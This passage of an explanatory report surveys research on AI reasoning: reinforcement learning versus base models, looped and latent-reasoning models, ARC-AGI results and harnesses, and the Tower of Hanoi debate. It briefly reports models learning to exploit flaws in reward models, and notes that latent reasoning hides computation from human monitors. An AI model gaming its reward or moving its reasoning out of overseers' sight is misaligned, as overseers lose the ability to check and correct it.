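In a separate comparison on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The same model after reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue's team concluded that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more likely but does not produce fundamentally new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from R1's chains of thought beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the base model's limits were not due to its architecture.

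With so many attempts, a model can also guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even a random number generator would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the base model had solved. On AIME, five of the six problems they could judge had at least one sound solution. That supports their interpretation, though six problems is a small sample. The base model's lead was also less uniform than their summary suggests. When they tested models trained with six different algorithms on the competition problems, three scored very slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts.

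The main reply is that such training runs were too short. Yue's team had left open what longer training would do. ProRL, another 2025 experiment, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Khatri and colleagues say it found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles from similarly prolonged training. But its starting model had already learned from R1 by distillation, and better average scores do not show whether that model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

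The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format. But when the researchers trained for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they regard as a modest real gain in reasoning.

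*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the obstacle to the fact that a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves, which was also true of R1-Zero. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order in which a model meets problems, can overcome this. The idea is plausible because practice on easier problems could raise the success rate on a harder one from zero to a level the algorithm can learn from. Microsoft's training applied a similar condition, keeping only problems that the current model solved in 10% to 80% of its attempts.

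These experiments support Yue's conclusion for short training on familiar kinds of problem. They don't settle what long, varied training does, and most of the models were small. The distinction between reliability and new ability matters less for long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost always fail. At 99% per step, it finishes 37% of the time. Someone using the second model would reasonably say that it had a new ability, even if it had learned no new kind of step. Epoch AI holds that reinforcement learning has let models complete long tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference compute.

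### Tasks that no program can check

Like R1-Zero's training, all these experiments mainly used problems whose answers software can check. According to Microsoft's report, the team discarded mathematics and science questions without a checkable answer. About a third of its problems had originally asked for a proof. The team rewrote these to ask for a definite result or dropped them, because grading proofs would have needed a stronger AI judge.

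Software is easier to check, but turning it into training tasks still takes a lot of filtering. Microsoft searched 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub for ones linked to a reported problem, with tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. About 4.9 million remained after the first stages of selection, and many of those were unsuitable because the written request was too vague to show what the tests would check. Requests in ordinary office work are often just as vague and rarely come with tests.

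Skills carry over between some kinds of task. When Microsoft included mathematics and science problems in its training for software engineering and tool use, performance on those multi-step tasks improved, but training on the multi-step tasks did not help with single-answer science problems. The report's best evidence of transfer comes from areas where programs can check much of the work.

For qualities such as helpfulness, Microsoft used AI judges and reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. A judge can be less capable than the model it grades, since recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. But DeepSeek had found that models learn to exploit flaws in such scores, and longer training gives them more chances to do so. None of the scaling curves measured so far covers this kind of reward. Khatri's curves come from mathematics and code, and Ord's slopes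 come mostly from a competition whose answers are all whole numbers.

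## Looped models: repeating layers instead of writing out steps

When a model reasons in writing, it passes results from its last layer back to its first only through the tokens it generates. A looped model instead sends the whole internal vector through the same layers again before it generates a token. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the intermediate results stay inside the network.

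Most looped models have three parts. A few opening layers turn the text into vectors, e. A middle block, R, then runs r times, and a few closing layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. Each loop computes

h(t+1) = R(h(t), e)

where h(t) is the state after t loops. The block receives e every time, so it can always draw on the original text. The table compares an ordinary network of 32 layers with an 8-layer block that runs four times.

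| | 32 distinct layers | 8 layers, run four times |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive layer steps | 32 | 32 |
| Computation per token | the same | the same |
| Layers to store | 32 | 8 |
| Depth can change after training | no | yes |

Looping saves memory but not computation. Four passes through 8 layers take as much arithmetic as one pass through 32. Looping also allows depth to vary with difficulty, so the same block could run twice for an easy token and ten times for a hard one.

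The design goes back to *Universal Transformers* (2018). A Universal Transformer applies the same parameters at every layer, as an LSTM does at every token, and updates the vectors at all positions at once. It also uses a method, invented for recurrent networks, for learning when to stop. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), many later versions dropped this method, which had a reputation for being unstable and hard to tune.

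### Training language models with loops

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained the first looped language model of substantial size. It has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, and the middle four layers form the loop. When the loop runs 32 times, a token passes through 132 layers, counting repeats. The team trained the model on about 800 billion tokens, mostly web text, scientific writing and code, and varied the number of loops at random so that it would work at many depths.

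Two earlier runs failed. In the first, the vectors for all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The third run succeeded after the team cut the learning rate and changed how the layers rescale their inputs.

| Loops | Easy science questions | Harder science questions | MMLU |
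|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 24.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

Guessing scores 25% on all three tests. Scores on easy questions rose little after eight loops, while scores on harder ones kept improving. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the model scored 0% with one loop and up to 42% with 32. The prompt included eight worked solutions and the model wrote out its own steps, so on this test the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

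Geiping's team also trained a copy that passed through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved about 10% of the GSM8K problems and the copy about 2%, but the looped model had used roughly ten times the compute. A fairer comparison is with OLMo-7B-0724, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters and roughly similar training compute. It scored 29% on GSM8K, but 50% on MMLU, compared with the looped model's 31%. The looped model's training text was unusually heavy in mathematics and code, which probably explains part of this difference.

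ByteDance's Ouro models used far more data. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight loops, but the loss kept jumping, so they cut them to four.

After each loop, a learned gate in Ouro estimates the probability that the model should stop. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.6 after the third, the cumulative probability of stopping is 0.2, then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8, the model stops after three loops. Training pushed the gate towards always using the maximum number of loops, because the deepest loop received the most training and so improved the most. To counter this, Zhu's team added a loss term that rewards spreading the probability over several depths.

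They compared the base models with Alibaba's Qwen3, whose developers used 36 trillion tokens.

| Base model | MMLU | BBH (hard reasoning) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 67.4 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2 | 71.0 | 59.6 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 74.6 | 80.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6 | 77.7 | 62.3 |

These scores are impressive for such small models, but running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation per token as running a 10-billion-parameter transformer. Ouro's final pretraining data included many questions with worked solutions, which may also explain much of its performance in mathematics. After training on written reasoning, the larger Ouro scored 50.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 66.7% for the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B.

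Both looped models did better at reasoning than at recall. Loops give a model more chances to use what its parameters store without increasing how much they can store. Zhu and colleagues found that small models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter with or without loops, but that looped models were better at combining facts. When Geiping's team supplied a relevant fact with each question on one science test, their model's score rose from 38% to 49%.

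### Coconut: vectors in place of words

Coconut, from Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta (2024), uses an ordinary transformer. During reasoning, it feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input instead of first choosing a word. After a few such vectors, the model returns to text and writes its answer. Each vector still takes up a position in the context, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out, whereas looping through the layers does not lengthen the context.

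Hao's team trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then gradually replaced the written steps with vectors, a method called Coconut. On the math benchmark GSM8K, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written steps and 16.5% for answering immediately. On a logic test that requires searching through many linked statements, it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written steps. Hao and colleagues think that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, while a written word commits the model to one. The GSM8K result shows that vectors don't outperform written steps on every kind of reasoning, and GPT-2 is far too small to show how a modern model would do.

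### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its ablations

In June 2025, Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Sapient reported that the model, with only 27 million parameters, scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver must infer the rule behind a coloured grid puzzle from a few examples. Sapient credited the result to a design inspired by the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for working out details. After the two modules update a shared state, the model produces a complete answer, and a learned signal determines whether to run the whole process again on the result. This outer loop can run up to 16 times.

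ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that HRM does well for its size. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of the system to see which mattered.

- An ordinary transformer of the same size, put in place of the two modules, came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the remaining gap.
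- Allowing one round of refinement during training raised the score by 13 points over none, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.
- A model trained with 16 passes but allowed only one when it answered still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points. Refinement therefore helped mainly by producing better parameters. Extra passes at answering time added less.
- Training only on the example pairs of the 400 puzzles in the evaluation set, without the other 560 training puzzles, still gave 31%.

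The last result matters most for claims about general ability. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives a grid and an identification number that training must already have linked to a rule, but not the puzzle's examples. It therefore cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training, whereas a person or a large language model can read the examples and try it straight away. *How to Train Your HRM* treats this extra training as part of the method. The training did not leak the answers, because Sapient used the worked examples and not the test grids.

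The Tiny Recursive Model, built by Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, goes further in the direction ARC Prize's findings suggest. It replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network of 7 million parameters, which repeatedly revises its state and its answer. In *Less is More* (2025), she reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, while another team won the score competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also treats the split into two modules as inessential, and uses other changes to raise HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku from 54.5% to 96.9%.

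A short conventional program can solve any ordinary Sudoku, so solving one doesn't require general intelligence. These puzzles have a fixed format and a single correct answer, which suits a method that repeatedly corrects a complete draft. A looped model's success on them shows that reusing a few parameters many times can replace a surprising amount of model size on such tasks. It is little evidence that the model could answer legal questions, which require a great deal of stored knowledge and can take any form.

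### The argument from the brain

Many connections in the brain run from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Geiping and colleagues note that much human thought happens through recurrent activity before a person says a word. In a single pass through a transformer, layer 40 cannot send anything back to layer 10. Critics infer that transformers lack something human thought needs. IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* also claims that language is primarily a tool for communication, not thought. Some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, which supports this claim.

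But a language model rarely answers in a single pass. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so the model and its text form a loop, which in theory is enough to solve any problem solvable in polynomial time. Critics can fairly reply that such a narrow loop is wasteful, but that is a weaker objection than saying the model has no feedback.

HRM is the closest thing to a test of the stronger claim, and its results count against the brain analogy. Much of its performance came from plain repetition, which machine learning researchers had used for years, and little came from the part modelled on the brain's hierarchy. The brain also differs from a transformer in its chemistry, its senses and the way it learns, and nothing in the argument shows that feedback is the difference that matters.

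### What one more loop is worth

Looping would be an obvious improvement if a repeated layer were as good as a new one. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that on synthetic problems such as addition, a small block of layers looped several times almost matched an ordinary network of the same total depth. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, extra loops helped 1.19 times as much as extra distinct layers.

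Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the exchange rate for ordinary text. They trained 116 models that ran their middle block one, two, four or eight times, with fewer layers in the block as the loops increased, so that the computation per token stayed the same. Then they extended the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A / (N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^α + B / D^β

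N₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once, N₂ is the number inside the loop, and r is the number of loops. A φ of 0 means that repetition adds nothing, and a φ of 1 means that a repeated block is worth as much as a new one. The best-fit value of φ was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, an 8-layer block that runs four times has roughly the capacity of 15 distinct layers but uses as much compute as 32. In one of the paper's examples, a looped model with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. The gap persisted in a larger test at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, where the looped model's loss was 0.061 higher. Even that test used a tiny fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4.

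Adding hyper-connections between the loops raised the exponent to 0.65. Training only the last few loops, a common shortcut that Geiping's team had used, lowered it to 0.38. Loss may understate how much loops help with reasoning, but Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematics and simple reasoning tasks at their scale, so the question remains open.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, reach a result more favourable to looping when the number of parameters is fixed. In models with 140 and 370 million parameters, they found that developers should increase loops and data together as compute grows. Their exponents imply that ten times the compute is best spent on about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many tokens. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a collection of benchmarks, close to the 25.4 of an ordinary model with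 1.3 billion. The two papers are compatible, because looping makes sense when memory is short, as on a phone, but distinct layers reduce the loss more when compute is the limit.

Prairie's team also tested the hope that a looped model could simply run longer on a harder problem. The loss after T loops followed

L(T) = L∞ + Z × e^(−zT)

where L∞ is a floor and Z and z are fitted constants. The gains nearly stopped at around the number of loops used in training, so a model trained with eight loops gained almost nothing from 16. This is a plateau in returns to inference compute, and it comes much sooner than for written reasoning, which models such as R1-Zero extended to tens of thousands of tokens.

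### Why most large models still write out their reasoning

Written reasoning suits the way developers already train models, because once an answer exists as text, the software can process all its tokens in parallel to update the parameters. With Coconut, the model must first compute its reasoning vectors one after another. Looped models can process a text's tokens in parallel, but each loop must wait for the previous one. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) notes that running a model N times per token multiplies its pretraining compute by about N. Developers could spend the same money on a larger ordinary model or more data.

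Developers can also reuse text. Books and websites contain worked solutions, and one model's chains of thought can train another, as R1's did. No comparable collection of internal vectors exists, and a model with different parameters couldn't use them anyway. Geiping and colleagues argue that looped models have a different advantage, because they can learn from ordinary text without special demonstrations of reasoning. That is true of pretraining, but reinforcement learning has been harder. Zhu's team tried it on Ouro and saw no significant gains. Standard software for generating answers quickly requires every token to take the same path through the network, but Ouro can stop looping early for some tokens. A version with four loops for every token trained normally but did no better, perhaps because the small models had little left to gain.

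People can also read a written chain of thought, though it may leave out what influenced the answer. They can't directly read a looped model's internal state, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's internal steps match its final answers more faithfully than written reasoning does. Researchers can run each loop's state through the output layer to see which token the model would predict at that point. This shows how the prediction changes, but not why.

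### GLM-5.4, a looped model with 750 billion parameters

As of July 2026, looped transformers had offered no clear path to flagship models with a trillion parameters, according to *Loop the Loopies!*. Researchers were working on loops for mixture-of-experts models, the design most large models now use, in which each token passes through only a small share of the parameters. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fitted scaling laws for these looped models. The models in *Looping Beyond Twice* (October 2026) had at most about 1.7 billion parameters.

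On 23 November, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters and appears to be the largest looped model so far. Z.ai made it by further training its finished GLM-5 to run 28 of its layers twice. The company did not train it from scratch because looped models trained that way had done worse than ordinary transformers at equal compute, which agrees with Schwethelm's measurements. According to the Russian news report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a controlled test on a 30-billion-parameter model showed a marked gain for about 10% more training compute.

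GLM-5.4 still writes out its reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that it used 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks because part of the computation had moved from the text into the loops. That makes answers shorter and leaves slightly less for a human monitor to read. The model also sometimes rechecks its work for too long, and Z.ai is studying ways to give hard tasks more loops than easy ones.

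Z.ai says that GLM-5.4 is as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The second pass alone is unlikely to explain this. Even if the model repeated every layer, and repeating a layer were worth as much as adding a new one, it would only match a model with about 1.5 trillion parameters. With Schwethelm's exponent, which comes from small models trained from scratch, the figure is closer to 1 trillion. Better data or later training could account for the rest of the claimed advantage. When GLM-5.4 was released, Z.ai had not published full benchmark tables or the model's weights, so outsiders could not measure the loop's contribution by running the model with and without the second pass.

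## ARC-AGI and the Tower of Hanoi study: tests meant to expose a limit

Small looped models reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on worked examples from the puzzles they would face. François Chollet had designed the test to defeat that kind of preparation, because he thought neural networks lacked an ability people have and that enough practice could hide this. In 2025, researchers at Apple looked for a limit differently, by giving reasoning models old puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, whose solutions get longer with each added piece. Both tests bear on the claim that models will lack some abilities however much developers scale them.

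### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure accounts for the range of tasks a system can learn, how unfamiliar they are, how much knowledge it started with and how much practice it had. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill level at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

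This is why Chollet doubts that scaling raises intelligence. A larger model trained on more text has more skills but also more experience, so a higher score doesn't show that it learns more efficiently. He pictures a language model as a store of millions of small programs, and a prompt as a request for one of them. With suitable training data, such a store could reach any level of skill at any task, but it couldn't put together a new program for a task unlike those in the data.

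ARC-AGI-1 tests for this with puzzles made of coloured grids. Each example is a pair of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a typical easy puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, some forming closed loops and others leaving a gap. The second grid is the same except that the cells inside the closed loops are yellow, so the rule is to fill any area the green lines enclose. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one, and about five minutes for the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

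### The scores and what they cost

| Test | System | Date | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, 6 attempts per puzzle | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 2025 | 24% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
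| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% | $26,098 in all |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% | $18,817 in all |

The o3 results come from Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024). The more expensive setting used 172 times as much compute as the cheaper one and scored 11.8 points higher. People had solved the puzzles for about $5 each. The dollar figures for o3 are estimates because OpenAI had not set a price for this version. ARC Prize has revised them twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted $6,677 for the cheaper run on 400 public puzzles, and ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for the same run.

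Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and accepted that it could adapt to tasks it hadn't seen before. He said it proved "architecture is everything", since no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same score. He was using "architecture" broadly. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought and used another model to evaluate them, but OpenAI hadn't published the design. As with R1, the result is better evidence for a new way of training and using a transformer than for a new network design.

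### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

In March 2026, ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, moved from static grid puzzles to small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced them, describes boards of 64 by 64 cells and at most seven kinds of action. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, work out how the game reacts, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

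The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model needs 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it needed 100, it would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first counts for only a fifteenth of the score. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions. A model that finished only the first level of every game, just within that limit, would therefore score (1/5)² × 1/15, or 0.27%. The best score at launch, 0.50%, was not far above that.

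ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

That estimate comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which is mainly about the harness, the program that connects a model to a test. The harness sends each board to the model as text, carries out the model's move, and controls how much of the earlier game the model sees next. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only its moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 boards. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. With these settings,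 GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 private games using two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the second harness raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The better run also cost less, at about $340 a game instead of $475. Human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

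Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

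Both harnesses measure something useful. The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike and tests whether a model can decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under those conditions. But a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, and the Provider Adapter is closer to how people use these models. It also gives no hints about the games. Researchers at Duke University had earlier written a harness with certain public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Astra's gain held across all the private games, so the adapter was not supplying strategies for particular games.

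### Why the scores rose

Larger pretraining runs explain little of the rise on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4 used over sixty times GPT-3's compute, yet GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o only 5%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest base models were still doing poorly in March 2026. Chollet was right that this kind of scaling would not be enough for his test.

Both added reasoning and practice raised scores. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. By 2026, ARC Prize believed that training data densely covered both grid tests, whether or not developers intended this. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles and, as in STaR, train on its own successful solutions. ARC Prize's evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think took the number 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta. ARC's files use these color codes, but the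 prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the test. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 therefore reflect both reasoning and practice, in unknown proportions.

The grid puzzles were also easier to solve by crude methods than Chollet had intended. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. By the end of 2024, cheap competition programs had together reached 81%. None of these programs could do anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles.

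ARC-AGI-3 is better protected because its private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Astra had practised on similar games. Still, in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models could finish the games, and it acknowledges that they did not.

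Astra therefore learns new games more efficiently than people do, as ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency. Chollet's 2019 definition is more demanding because it also counts the experience a system had before the test. The test's score excludes the pretraining text and all the computation between moves.

Chollet has recently praised reasoning models but doubts how far they reach. In April, before Astra, *ARC-AGI-3*, which he helped to write, argued that they can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and software can check the answers exactly. It argued that people's reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in that way. ARC Prize's September post, which Chollet reviewed, calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human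 can. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its terms after the fact. In 2024, Chollet wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when they can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. These tests fit Chollet's criterion less well, because ordinary people would find them hard too.

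### Apple's growing puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river. Simulators checked every move. The study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 to compare answers with and without long reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and none could use tools.

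On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks; R1 solved the puzzle in 18% of attempts with eight disks and in none with nine. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the prompt contained the complete method, they failed at about the same size.

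To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. If every move has the same chance of being right, the chance of a perfect run is that probability raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
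|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the number of disks, would seem to collapse between five and ten disks without any change in how it reasons, because the chance of an error compounds as the solution gets longer. This could explain much of the sharp drop in the graphs.

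Accumulated small errors can't explain everything Apple found, however. With eight disks, models typically made their first mistake around move 40. A steady error rate of one in 40 would ruin more than half of all attempts with five disks, but Claude solved those almost every time. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so its reliability varied irregularly with the size of the puzzle. On river crossings it went wrong after about four moves, too soon for accumulated errors to be the cause. Apple's team suspects that larger river crossings are rare on the web and that the models had seldom seen them. If so, that result has more to do with familiarity, which was Chollet's concern, than with length.

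### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Alex Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, calculated that one move takes about 10 tokens, so listing the moves for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. At most 12 disks would fit. Some models' answers included a statement that they were stopping to avoid writing too much. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

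He also found that some of the river crossings had no solution, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across, so the study had given models zero on puzzles that cannot be solved.

Shojaee's team accepted both corrections and kept its conclusion. The revised paper drops puzzles with more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs. The collapse remains because it also occurs in smaller puzzles. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and most models already failed at crossings with three pairs, which take 11 moves. Lawsen notes that the collapse comes well before the token limit and attributes it to models stopping early. Stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves a sixth of the way through a solution. Shojaee's team also checked whether random choice among likely tokens caused the failures,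 but R1 still failed at eight disks when it always picked the likeliest token.

The two sides disagree most about the program. Lawsen takes it as proof that the models understand the puzzle. Apple's team replies that well-known solutions are probably in the training data, and compares tool use to a student using software to solve an integral in an exam meant to test integration. That reply is fair given the study's purpose, but it is weaker on the question of human-level AI, since few employers would object to an accountant using a spreadsheet. The study gives good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, but not that larger or later models must be.

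### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning. Each call covered one move. The prompt gave the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

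The software asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong alternative, a required lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of one in 1,000, close to what Meyerson's team measured for short answers, this gives the following results.

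| Required lead | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision roughly a thousand times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two test runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong both times. The software also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often a sign of faulty reasoning. Errors still clustered a little, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to decide.

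People had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and two answers counted as the same vote only if they matched exactly. Few office tasks come with a ready strategy, a division into steps, or answers that can be compared this way. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test execution separately from insight. They showed clearly that a weaker model than those Apple tested could carry out a procedure thousands of times longer once it had a short prompt for each move and a vote among repeated answers to correct its mistakes.

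### Do errors have to compound?

LeCun has turned the same multiplication into an argument against language models in general. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slide, in which e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones and n is the number of tokens:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance of being correct. On his slide, LeCun calls this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

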